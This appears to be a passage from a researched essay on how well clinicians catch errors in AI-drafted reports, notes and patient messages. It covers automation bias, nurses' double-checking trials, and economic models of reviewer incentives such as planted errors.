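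*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether independent checks work when nurses actually do them. In simulated medication rounds with planted errors, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked both alone and in pairs whose members checked separately. The middle column below shows what a pair would catch if both nurses performed as well as one nurse alone and their misses were unrelated.

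| Nurses | One nurse caught | A pair would catch if misses were unrelated | Pairs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 88.6% | 77.7% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 92.7% | 67.0% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 86.5% | 82.5% |

Experienced nurses came close to the figure that multiplication predicts. Early-career nurses did no better with a partner. Their results dropped slightly, but that could be due to chance.

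The researchers found signs of social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share the task. Early-career nurses caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Hiding the first answer can't prevent this, because the first checker relaxes before giving an answer. The same could happen to a signer who knows a colleague will read the report next.

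Independent checks also added about five minutes to each set of medicines. The nurses had 640 chances to catch an error in 1,160 doses, and they may have been more alert than they would be on a ward where most doses are correct.

### The argument for fewer, stricter checks

The published reviews don't settle whether hospitals should keep double-checks. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019; in print 2020) found 13 studies, only three of good quality. One of the three linked double-checks to fewer errors, another found no significant link, and the third measured only how often nurses did the checks. The review found insufficient evidence that double-checks reduce errors or harm.

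The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US non-profit, disagreed. ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* points out that all seven studies that compared error rates favoured double-checks, although several were weak. Part of the dispute concerns a single simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, which was too small to decide the matter. Seven of the 21 pairs assigned to double-check noticed a wrong dose, compared with two of the 22 pairs assigned to single-check. ISMP counts this as evidence for double-checks, while Koyama and colleagues count it as showing no significant association.

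ISMP recommends independent checks only for a few of the most dangerous medicines and tasks, and explicitly not for every high-risk medicine or every child. It wants hospitals to first consider barcode scanning and alerts that block an order. It argues that a few well-placed checks will work better than many, because lack of time is a common reason checks fail. It also wants the second person to ask whether the drug and dose make sense for the patient, instead of just matching the label to the order.

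The Australian hospital's results don't refute this position, because its policy covered about 70% of doses and its nurses hardly ever checked independently. The 2026 trial gives ISMP some support, at least for experienced nurses. But according to Westbrook, the nurses in that trial overwhelmingly said independent checks weren't feasible on a busy ward. Westbrook wants hospitals to let nurses decide when they need a second check.

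Westbrook also cites a US children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk medicines. Over 40 months and 4,417 children, errors and deaths did not increase. This challenges ISMP more directly, because it most wants to keep some checks for these medicines. However, ISMP is mainly concerned with rare catastrophic errors, and 4,417 children may be too few to reveal a change in their frequency.

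*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of why nurses skip double-checks and what makes them more likely to do the checks. The reasons for skipping include interruptions, crowded medication rooms, the lack of a free colleague and junior nurses' reluctance to question senior ones. Training doesn't fix most of these. After one Malaysian neonatal unit retrained its nurses and introduced a written procedure, second checks of dose calculations fell from 79% of doses to 5%, mainly because nurses couldn't find a colleague or didn't want to interrupt one.

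A US rehabilitation unit raised the share of insulin doses with a recorded double-check from 35% to 72% by using stickers for the second nurse to sign, though a sticker records only a signature. Zhao and colleagues suggest that software should have each nurse enter a calculation separately and flag any difference.

### Designing the second look

A sign-off rule should state exactly what the second person may see, because the word "independent" is ambiguous. ISMP uses it for a check made without knowing the first result, while Coolen and colleagues use it for a reading in which the second radiologist knows the first opinion.

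The system should hide the first answer by default. In the English screening software, the second reader could change the blind setting during a session. A stricter system would not show the first answer until the second reader had saved their own.

An AI draft is itself a first answer, so if two radiologists start from the same draft, it primes both, even if neither sees the other's verdict. At least one of them should read the scan before opening the draft. Reading the scan first takes longer than checking a draft, and the radiology group's two minutes per report wouldn't be enough, so the group should reserve this practice for cases where a miss would be serious.

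The second reader's own answer has to be specific enough for someone to disagree with, such as a dose, a measurement or a decision to recall, rather than just "reviewed". Two radiologists' free-text reports will never match word for word, so the software should collect a few important items, such as whether there is a fracture, along with the nodule measurement from the longer attestation. It can then reveal the draft and compare the answers. The reader may still change their mind, but the original answer should stay on record with the time it was entered. Because the software flags any disagreement, a junior doctor doesn't have to raise it with a senior one. Reading a scan both before and after seeing the AI's answer may also affect how jurors judge a missed finding, as a later section explains.

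Disagreements should go to a third person, and the report should stay unsigned until that person decides. It would be sensible to show the third person both answers without saying which came from the AI or the more senior doctor, though none of these studies tested that. Where a miss is much worse than a false alarm, the group could instead follow the older Dutch practice of acting on any concern that either reader still holds after they discuss it.

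The group also has to allow time for arbitration. Blinded readers in England disagreed on 3.6% of all women, but on about 39% of the women whom the first reader wanted to recall. At rates in that range, the group's 100 riskiest reports might need 4 to 39 arbitrations a day. At two minutes each, these would take 8 to 78 minutes, and the six signers are already 40 minutes over their limit.

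## What reviewers miss when the draft comes from AI

Second readers in England were about five percentage points more likely to recall a woman when they could see that a colleague had recalled her. Wrong AI suggestions have changed readers' answers far more, though mostly in experiments with many more AI errors than a signer would normally see.

### When the AI marks nothing

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, as they judged 60 mammograms. The readers first worked alone, then six weeks later judged the same mammograms with commercial software that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately chose mammograms on which the software did badly. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and put false marks on 14 of the 20 normal scans.

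Of the 14 cancers that the software missed, readers caught a median of 71% (ten cancers) alone but only 39% (five or six) with AI. They also searched the images slightly less with AI, pausing their gaze 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, but a change that small seems unlikely to explain the whole drop. Some readers may have looked straight at a tumour and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it.

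False marks did less harm. With AI, readers correctly cleared 39% of the falsely marked normal scans, up from 21% when they read the same scans alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram for which six of the ten readers recommended recall when working alone. Only two did with AI, even though the software had marked three areas. Its suspicion scores for those areas were 35% or lower, which may have reassured the readers.

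Both results involve fewer recalls, and everyone used the AI in the second round. The readers may have become more reluctant to recall women for some other reason, such as having seen the images before. A comparison group that read twice without AI would have shown how much this mattered. Hall (2026) adds in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers had little experience with AI support and that the study tested only one company's software.

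Radiologists also speed up in everyday work when AI finds nothing. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* covers 18,680 chest X-rays read by 11 radiologists, who could see the AI's results for two months and not for another two. Seeing the result cut the average reading time from 13.1 seconds to 10.8 when the AI had detected no abnormality, but saved no time when it had detected one. All the savings therefore came from X-rays on which only the radiologist could still catch anything the AI had missed.

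In the eye-tracking study *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI. They spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This narrower search is efficient when the AI marks the right place, but it can lead radiologists to miss a cancer the AI didn't mark.

Whether readers find more cancers overall with AI depends on how often the AI misses them. Suppose it misses 10% of cancers, and readers' sensitivity on those falls by 32 percentage points, as it did in the eye-tracking experiment. Their overall sensitivity then falls by 3.2 points, unless the AI's marks help them catch more of the other cancers. Catching an extra 3.6% of those would make up the loss. If the AI misses 20%, they need to catch an extra 8%. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists with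 AI support found more cancers than standard double reading did, so the AI evidently helped more than it harmed there.

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the radiologist Filippo Pesapane contrasts Taib's results with a study published a week later, in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards that of breast specialists. Pesapane thinks the difference comes from who was reading beside the AI. The choice of cases could also explain much of it, since Taib and colleagues filled their test with cases the AI had got wrong.

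### When the AI proposes an answer

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested wrong answers instead of missing marks. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram, but the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

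| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Misleading suggestions don't explain the whole gap between the columns, because correct ones probably helped some radiologists reach the right rating. Separating the two effects would have required ratings of the same scans without any suggestion.

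Sánchez cautions that real systems make far fewer mistakes and that the ratings had no consequences, so the figures don't show how often AI would mislead radiologists in practice. But fewer mistakes could make each one more persuasive. A radiologist who sees a wrong suggestion in three cases out of ten has good reason to become suspicious, while one who sees one in a hundred may not.

False suggestions misled these radiologists badly, which is odd because false marks hardly affected Taib's readers. Sánchez's explanation, which is plausible but untested, is that a reader can check a marked area easily by looking at it, whereas checking a conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching it independently. An AI-drafted report consists mostly of conclusions, so it is probably harder for a signer to check than a set of marks.

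Telling signers to be wary of machines may not be enough. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whichever source was named. In a third experiment, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI worked through six written cases. One group received deliberately wrong AI advice on three of the cases, and it reasoned less accurately than the group that received unaltered advice. Because all 44 had taken the course, the trial shows that training doesn't eliminate the problem, but not whether training reduces it.

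### Faulty replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested the kind of review that many doctors now do between appointments. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients and asked them to review and edit each one. Four drafts contained a significant error. One got a medicine's name wrong, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

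Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent these faulty drafts without edits, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Only five of the 20 noticed the error in the reply about the child. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 physicians missed each error and that physicians missed two-thirds of the errors on average. One physician corrected all four errors.

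These figures also show that some physicians edited a draft but left the error in. For each faulty draft, at least 13 physicians missed the error and at most nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four must have changed something else. A manager who took any edit as proof of a proper review would have been wrong about those physicians.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made them less vigilant. But nobody in the study answered the messages without a draft, so we don't know how many physicians would have recognised the ketoacidosis from the patient's message alone.

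Human review can do much better with other kinds of mistake. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI tools that write clinical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often looks wrong on the page. Omissions may be particularly hard to spot, according to the review, because the reader has to recognise what is absent. The two most dangerous of Biro's faulty replies read well but left out the urgent diagnosis.

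Clinicians also have more freedom in real work than they did in this experiment. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in hospital pilots used few AI-drafted replies and nearly always edited the ones they used. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals at a New York health system used about 19% of the drafts over 11 months. People who can ignore a poor draft are less likely to send it, but they may still choose a wrong one that is pleasant and fluent.

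### Visit notes in everyday use

The best figures on serious errors in AI-drafted visit notes come from a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked 31 physicians to rate some of the drafts from their own visits. Of the 356 drafts they rated, 19 (5.3%) contained an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft wrongly told the patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, and another wrongly recorded diabetes.

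The software's supplier separately reported how much physicians had edited 960 drafts. The physicians left 143 (14.9%) unedited. If serious errors were as common in those 143 drafts as in the rated ones, seven or eight went into patients' records with a serious error. The true number could be lower, because physicians may have left the best drafts alone. The researchers didn't link the two sets of notes, so nobody can check.

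The 5.3% may also be too low. The physicians usually rated a draft within hours of the visit, but they could report only the errors they noticed. Omissions were the most common problem, affecting 18% of the rated drafts, and a physician who forgot part of the conversation would not notice that the note left it out.

Physicians found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated but edited about 85% of the drafts in a separate sample, so many of the edits were probably improvements rather than corrections. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words, while another changed 69.3%. A hospital that required a minimum amount of editing would therefore mostly be measuring personal habits and specialties.

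Clinicians' edits to AI-drafted notes mostly concern medicine rather than style. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edited passages from 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine. About 40% of the edits involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30% involved symptoms and 27% involved medicines. Only about 7% concerned tone or how certain the note sounded. A passage could fall into several categories. Some edits corrected facts, while others made a vague but acceptable statement more precise, such as changing "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy". The study sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so it can't show what they overlooked in notes they left unedited.

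Family doctors in Britain describe similar habits. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,003 of them in August 2025, 141 of whom used AI scribes. Of these users, 32% said they found errors often or always, and 57% said they corrected errors often or almost always. Another 16% said they corrected no more than a tenth of their notes.

The doctors who reported few errors might have unusually good drafts, perhaps because their patients come alone with simple problems. Users reported more errors when several people were in the room, when the patient had a complicated history, and when the patient's first language wasn't English. But a doctor who hardly reads the drafts would also report few errors, and we can't tell from a survey which explanation is right. These doctors were also early adopters, who may have liked the software more than their colleagues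 would.

### Does review get worse with time?

The clearest sign that reviewers' behavior changes over time comes from a laboratory experiment in which Hong and colleagues (2025) had five radiologists review AI-drafted reports on 756 chest X-rays. According to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, the share of drafts they accepted without revision rose from 54.6% to 60.2% as the study went on. Their average reading time fell from 25.8 seconds to 19.3.

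The drafts all came from the same AI model, so they probably didn't improve. The radiologists may have learned which phrases they could safely leave alone, or they may have started checking less. Hong and colleagues point out that greater acceptance didn't necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports, and call for studies in real clinics of whether long exposure changes what radiologists will accept.

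A much larger set of records shows no such trend. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* (Sanmark, 2026) analysed how 1,295 clinicians at a Swedish health-care company edited AI-drafted notes over 18 months. The median editing time was 84.0 seconds in each clinician's first two months and 84.5 seconds afterwards. The share of notes with no recorded edits also hardly changed, from 42.4% to 41.2%.

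The software may have helped keep these habits steady. It doesn't let clinicians transfer a note to the patient's record until a required review period has passed, and managers can monitor how often clinicians edit. The data from the later period also excludes clinicians who gave up on the software early.

The measurements are weak evidence of how much clinicians read. Editing time ran from the first change to the last, including any phone calls in between, but excluded any reading before the first change. The main analysis also left out 138,196 notes with no edits, which are the first place to look for rubber-stamping. Clinicians might have approved these notes as written, edited them later in the hospital's record system, or discarded them, and the researchers couldn't tell which.

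A serious decline in reviewing could go unnoticed even with a perfect record of edits. If the invented radiology group's signers become inattentive and correct 7 errors a day instead of 14, but still make all their other changes, at most 7 more of the 1,000 reports go out unedited. The unedited share then rises by at most 0.7 percentage points. That would hardly attract attention, since the Swedish share moved by 1.2 points and nobody suggested that the change meant anything.

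Reviewers could also lose some of the skill their review depends on. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who search the bowel for growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one such growth 28.4% of the time in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. Differences in the patients or the season may account for some of the drop, and it may not last. If the drop is real, a hospital can't assume that its signers will be as good at catching the AI's errors after a year as they were when hired.

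### Why fewer edits can be good or bad news

Fewer edits could mean that the drafts have improved, that signers have learned which changes aren't worth making, or that they have stopped checking. Suppose the radiology group's signers edit fewer reports in June than in January. The table shows what might have happened to a day's errors under each explanation.

| Period and explanation | Errors in the drafts | Errors signers correct | Errors that get through |
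|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| June, if the drafts are better | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| June, if signers make fewer needless changes | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| June, if signers check less carefully | 20 | 7 | 13 |

The group can't tell from the number of corrections whether the drafts have improved or the signers are checking less carefully, because signers correct seven errors a day in both cases. It also has to know how many errors the drafts contained. One way to find out is to save the original drafts and have a radiologist who hasn't seen them read a random sample of the scans. Comparing those readings with the drafts shows whether the drafts have improved, and comparing them with the signed reports shows what the signers missed. Planted errors measure the signers' catch rate more directly, as a later section explains.

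Drafts do sometimes improve. Researchers at Dartmouth increased accuracy by 33% and reduced editing by 26% by adapting AI-written replies to each physician's communication style, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). At the New York health system, staff used 12% of the drafts at first and 20% after the hospital refined its instructions to the AI. It would be unfair to treat either the reduced editing or the increased use as evidence of carelessness.

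Reading time, like editing, can fall without signers checking any less, because they finish sooner when they stop rewriting acceptable sentences. A drop is much more worrying if it is largest for reports that later prove to contain errors. The group would need to look at those reports separately, because they are too few to affect the average.

### Where review seems to hold up

The strongest evidence in favour of AI drafts comes from Northwestern Medicine, a system of 12 hospitals around Chicago. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using AI drafts with 11,980 they had reported earlier without them. The average time per report fell 15.5%, from 189 seconds to 160. Radiologists who didn't use the drafts showed no similar change.

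Other radiologists then reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which ones had started as AI drafts. They found no difference in clinical accuracy or writing quality. The radiologists later issued corrections to 17 of the reports with AI drafts (0.14%) and 16 of those without (0.13%).

For a typical chest X-ray, these radiologists' word changes amounted to 31% of the length of the draft, and for other X-rays 63%, so they clearly weren't just clicking "approve". A weaker draft may have kept them involved. The same radiologists might read a better system's draft differently if only one word in a hundred needed changing.

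The study can't rule out a modest increase in serious errors. Half of the 800 reviewed reports came from AI drafts. If serious errors had doubled from 2% to 4%, reviewers would have found about 16 in the AI-drafted half and 8 in the other, a gap that could easily arise by chance. Corrections are even less informative, because a radiologist issues one only if somebody notices the mistake. The drafts also weren't randomly assigned, so radiologists may have chosen them for easier X-rays.

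In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) planted one to three errors in half of the AI-style drafts for 20 chest CTs. Three readers finished their reports 24% faster with the drafts than with a standard template. They also left slightly fewer clinically significant errors, though the difference in errors could be due to chance. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, which may have shown the readers where to check. Three readers are too few to support a firm conclusion, and four of the researchers worked part-time for a company that sells radiology AI.

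In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who edited AI drafts wrote better reports than those who wrote their own. Reviewers gave the AI-assisted reports an average score of 4.36 and the others 4.12. A senior radiologist then revised every report before anyone used it. For an inexperienced radiologist, the benefit of a good draft may well outweigh the risk of following a bad one, especially when someone else checks the result.

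### Readers who distrust the AI

Some reviewers are harder on AI than on their colleagues. In the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, either AI or a radiologist read each mammogram before a second reader did. The second reader's odds of deciding correctly were about twice as high when AI went first, after adjusting for whether the first reader was right. This was mainly because second readers overturned more of the AI's false alarms than of the radiologists'.

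This doesn't prove that second readers distrusted machines, because the AI's false alarms may have been easier to recognise. Second readers rejected 63% of its marks on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on harmless lumps, which look more like cancer. Still, they corrected 19.1% of first readers' errors when they knew whether the first reader was AI or human, and 13.6% when they didn't. The researchers assigned that information at random, so the label itself probably made a difference, and it would be cheap for a hospital to copy.

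The second readers were better at removing false alarms than at finding missed cancers. They removed 193 of 394 false alarms but found the cancer in only 20 of the 52 readings where the first reader had missed it. These figures combine AI and human first readers, and count each second reader's judgment of one breast as one reading. Taib's readers had the same weakness with unmarked cancers.

Distrust also led to mistakes. In 13 readings, a second reader dismissed a cancer that the AI had correctly marked. They never dismissed a correct mark from a human. Most of the 13 tumours were small or subtle, and in six cases the second reader didn't know that the mark came from AI. The readers may have learned to ignore such marks after seeing many false alarms. An organisation that measures only how often its signers overrule the AI would count these 13 mistakes as healthy scepticism.

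### Giving the reviewer a different job

Google's researchers have tried to change what the physician reviews. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), an AI system called g-AMIE interviews the patient but may not give individual medical advice. It prepares a clinical note and a message to the patient. A primary care physician reviews both on a screen the researchers designed with such physicians, and decides whether to authorise the plan. Experienced physicians supervise nurse practitioners and physician assistants in a similar way.

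The physician doesn't have to review the case while the patient waits, which removes one reason to hurry. The ban on advice also gives a physician the chance to stop a mistake in the AI's plan before it reaches the patient. But the physician still depends on the AI's questions. If it never asks a patient with a sore calf about a recent long flight, the note can be entirely accurate and still give the physician no reason to suspect a blood clot. To catch the omission, the physician has to decide, before reading the note, what the interview should have covered.

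## Giving signers a reason to keep reading

Thinking a case through before opening the AI's note takes effort, and with a good AI system it rarely reveals a problem. Whether signers keep doing it depends partly on what they would lose by stopping.

### When reading pays

For a signer who weighs only their own costs and benefits, reading a draft pays when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

Here *p* is the chance that the draft contains an important error, and *q* is the chance that a signer who reads it catches the error. *L* is the signer's average loss from a missed error, and *c* is the time and effort the signer spends reading.

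In the invented radiology group, *p* is 2% and *q* is 70%. Suppose the signers earn a fee per report, so each review takes $5 of their own time. Reading then pays only if *L* exceeds about $357. If the AI improves until only 0.2% of its drafts contain an important error, *L* must exceed about $3,570, because signers must read ten times as many drafts for each error they catch.

*L* is an average over all missed errors, most of which never have consequences for the signer. If one in 100 does, it has to cost the signer over $35,700 at the first error rate and over $357,000 at the second.

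The table shows what happens if *L* is $500.

| AI's error rate | *L* needed for reading to pay | What the signers do | Errors that get through per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $357 | Read | 6 |
| 1% | $714 | Sign unread | 10 |
| 0.2% | $3,571 | Sign unread | 2 |

Halving the AI's error rate makes patients worse off here, because the signers stop reading. If the error rate falls below 0.6%, patients are better off with unread reports than they were with the original AI and review. But even at the lowest error rate, if each missed error does $10,000 of harm to patients, reading would cost $5 per report and prevent $14 of harm. The signers skip it because they bear only a twentieth of the harm.

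People who use AI describe rationing their attention in roughly this way. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Some hadn't noticed that they were checking less. One realised only when the AI cited an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it". The formula covers deliberate choices, but not lapses like this one.

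### Why paying for accuracy gets expensive

In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. The pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. A firm may therefore rationally delay adopting better AI, use it without oversight and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. In the table, a group choosing between the 2% and 1% systems would have reason to pick the worse one. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites earlier work by Athey and colleagues, which similarly concluded that investing less in reliability can be worthwhile if it keeps humans gathering information.

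Paying signers a set amount for every correct report is expensive because nearly all of the money rewards them for drafts that the AI got right. Suppose reading a report takes $5 of effort and raises the chance that it is correct from 98% to 99.4%. To make that 1.4-point gain worth the effort, the group must pay $357 per correct report, or about $355,000 a day for $5,000 worth of reading. If the AI's error rate were 0.2% instead of 2%, the daily bill would be about $3.6 million.

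Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that no pay formula can fully solve this if it depends only on which outputs were correct. Such formulas include spot checks, bonuses for high overall accuracy and comparisons with colleagues' answers. Effort improves the result only when the AI has made a mistake, so extra effort raises accuracy by an amount proportional to *p*. To keep effort worthwhile, pay has to rise ever more steeply as accuracy approaches 100%, and total pay has no upper limit.

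How fast pay must grow depends on the pay rule. If pay is proportional to the number of correct outputs, it must grow at least as fast as 1/*p*, as in the example. For other rules, the proof guarantees only that pay grows at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/*p*, if the worker values every dollar equally. Cutting errors from 2% to 0.2% multiplies 1/*p* by ten but raises its logarithm by only 59%. Pay that grows without limit may therefore grow much more slowly than the $3.6 million suggests, although the logarithmic rate is a minimum and the real cost could be higher.

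The proof assumes that the worker knows the AI's error rate, that the employer can't observe effort, and that pay never drops below zero. The last assumption matters a great deal because, without it, a $357 fine for each missed error would motivate reading just as well as a $357 payment for each correct report, and would cost a careful signer only about $2.14 per report on average.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a random share of the AI's outputs and paying a bonus for each one the worker corrects. In the group's terms, reading now pays when

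*q* × (*p* × *L* + *r* × *b*) > *c*,

where *r* is the share of drafts with a planted error and *b* is the bonus. The second term doesn't shrink as the AI improves. Even if *L* were zero, 20 planted errors a day and a bonus of $357 would make reading worthwhile. Signers would catch 14 of the 20, so the bonuses would cost $5,000 a day whether the AI's own error rate was 2% or 0.2%.

The scheme fails if workers can tell which drafts contain planted errors, because they then have no reason to read the other drafts. Partial suspicion does less damage. The scheme still beat the alternatives in a simulation where workers underestimated the chance of a planted error by a fifth. But all the workers in these tests were simulated to follow the model's assumptions, so the tests can't show how real signers would respond.

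### Small differences in skill

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to the AI unchecked, or give it to the AI and check the result. Its condition for checking resembles the reading formula but includes the cost of repairs. If correcting a bad report takes a radiologist another ten minutes, worth $25, the threshold for *L* rises from $357 to $382.

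In the worked example, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. The worker gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure, so delegating a task to the AI unchecked lowers the worker's expected payoff by 10% of 14, or 1.4 units. A worker who is bad at spotting AI errors does the task by hand if the effort amounts to slightly less than 1.4 units, and delegates it unchecked if it amounts to slightly more. Two nearly identical workers can therefore end up with success rates of 75% and 65%. If the AI improves to 70%, the switching point drops to 0.7 units, and more of these weak checkers stop doing the work themselves.

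The change between doing the work and delegating it is sudden. Among workers who delegate, checking starts near zero and increases gradually with skill. The change to delegating also becomes gradual if relying more heavily on the AI has growing drawbacks of its own.

The model assumes that workers know their own success rate and the AI's, and care only about their own payoff. Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate its terms from real data, using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician got every finding right in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 when using AI, while the average time fell from 173 seconds to 117. This is consistent with faster work and weak checking, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

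### Where professionals differ from the models

Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists by Alex Moehring and collaborators. The AI outperformed roughly three-quarters of the radiologists, so most would have scored higher by copying its answers, as a free-riding worker does. Yet those who could see its predictions did no better on average than those who couldn't. They gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement, and treated its opinion as new evidence even though it came largely from the same information as their own.

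That doesn't fit well with a model in which people make an effort only if someone pays them. But these radiologists knew they were in a study, and they might behave differently after months of routine drafts.

Professionals also don't fit the assumptions about pay. Most earn a salary or a fee per report, not a reward per correct answer, and they can lose money, a job or a licence over a serious mistake. Their employers can see some of their effort in activity logs. Many also want to get the diagnosis right, which adds to *L* at no financial cost. Wharton's article on the contracting paradox warns that "Professional norms alone are not enough" to sustain attention. This may be true, but it can't be shown with a model that leaves out professional norms.

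Few signers know the AI's real error rate either. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model workers who divide limited time between tasks. If workers judge the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always improves the joint result. If they overrate it, they cut their own effort too much, and a better AI can make the result worse. If they underrate it, the result still improves, but more slowly.

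Telling signers the measured error rate should therefore give them more reason to read if they overestimate the AI, but less if they underestimate it. The radiology group could miss more errors after publishing an accurate figure, because its signers bear so little of the harm.

### Rare errors are harder to see

Even people who are trying hard miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) describes a simulated baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. One explanation is that people give up searching sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* (2017) notes that many misses occur because the observer never looks at the target.

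The best evidence from real work comes from a Boston hospital. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal screening workload over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases, and the 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

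The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways besides how common cancer was, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rarity. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, since radiologists should try harder for patients who seem real. They also found a similar pattern among only the six radiologists who took part in both settings.

Researchers also disagree about how rarity affects readers. In a laboratory study by Gur and colleagues, it didn't change how well radiologists could tell diseased cases from healthy ones overall. Readers may instead become more reluctant to call something abnormal, which produces more misses but fewer false alarms. The Boston results fit this explanation, with false alarms on 20% of healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could be due to chance. Repetition may also contribute, because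 people who keep giving the same answer start giving it too quickly. Someone who clicks "sign" several hundred times a day is clearly at risk of this.

In the reading formula, *q* can therefore fall along with *p*. If the group's catch rate dropped by the same proportion as in Boston, from 70% to about 56%, the threshold for *L* at an error rate of 0.2% would rise from $3,570 to about $4,500. The size of the drop is a guess, because nobody in these experiments was checking written drafts. Naito makes the same general argument, that verifying very accurate output can become more expensive rather than less.

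Most attempts to fix the problem have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including forcing a delay before answering, video-recording the searchers, and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. A minimum review time, like the one in the Swedish scribe software, can stop a signer from approving notes instantly, but it probably won't help much with rare errors.

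### Paying for time and for caught errors

Protected review time lowers *c*. If the group pays its signers by the hour, and they can't earn more or leave earlier by signing faster, two minutes of reading no longer costs them $5. Suppose they would still pay 50 cents to avoid the tedium. The threshold for *L* then falls to about $36 at an error rate of 2%, and to $357 at 0.2%. Paying per report raises *c*, because signers who skip a review can use the time to earn another fee. Time pressure has a similar effect in Huang and colleagues' model, where a tight budget can rule out both manual work and thorough checking.

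Paid time makes it easier for signers to read, but they can still spend the two minutes on something else. The group might therefore add a reward for catching planted errors.

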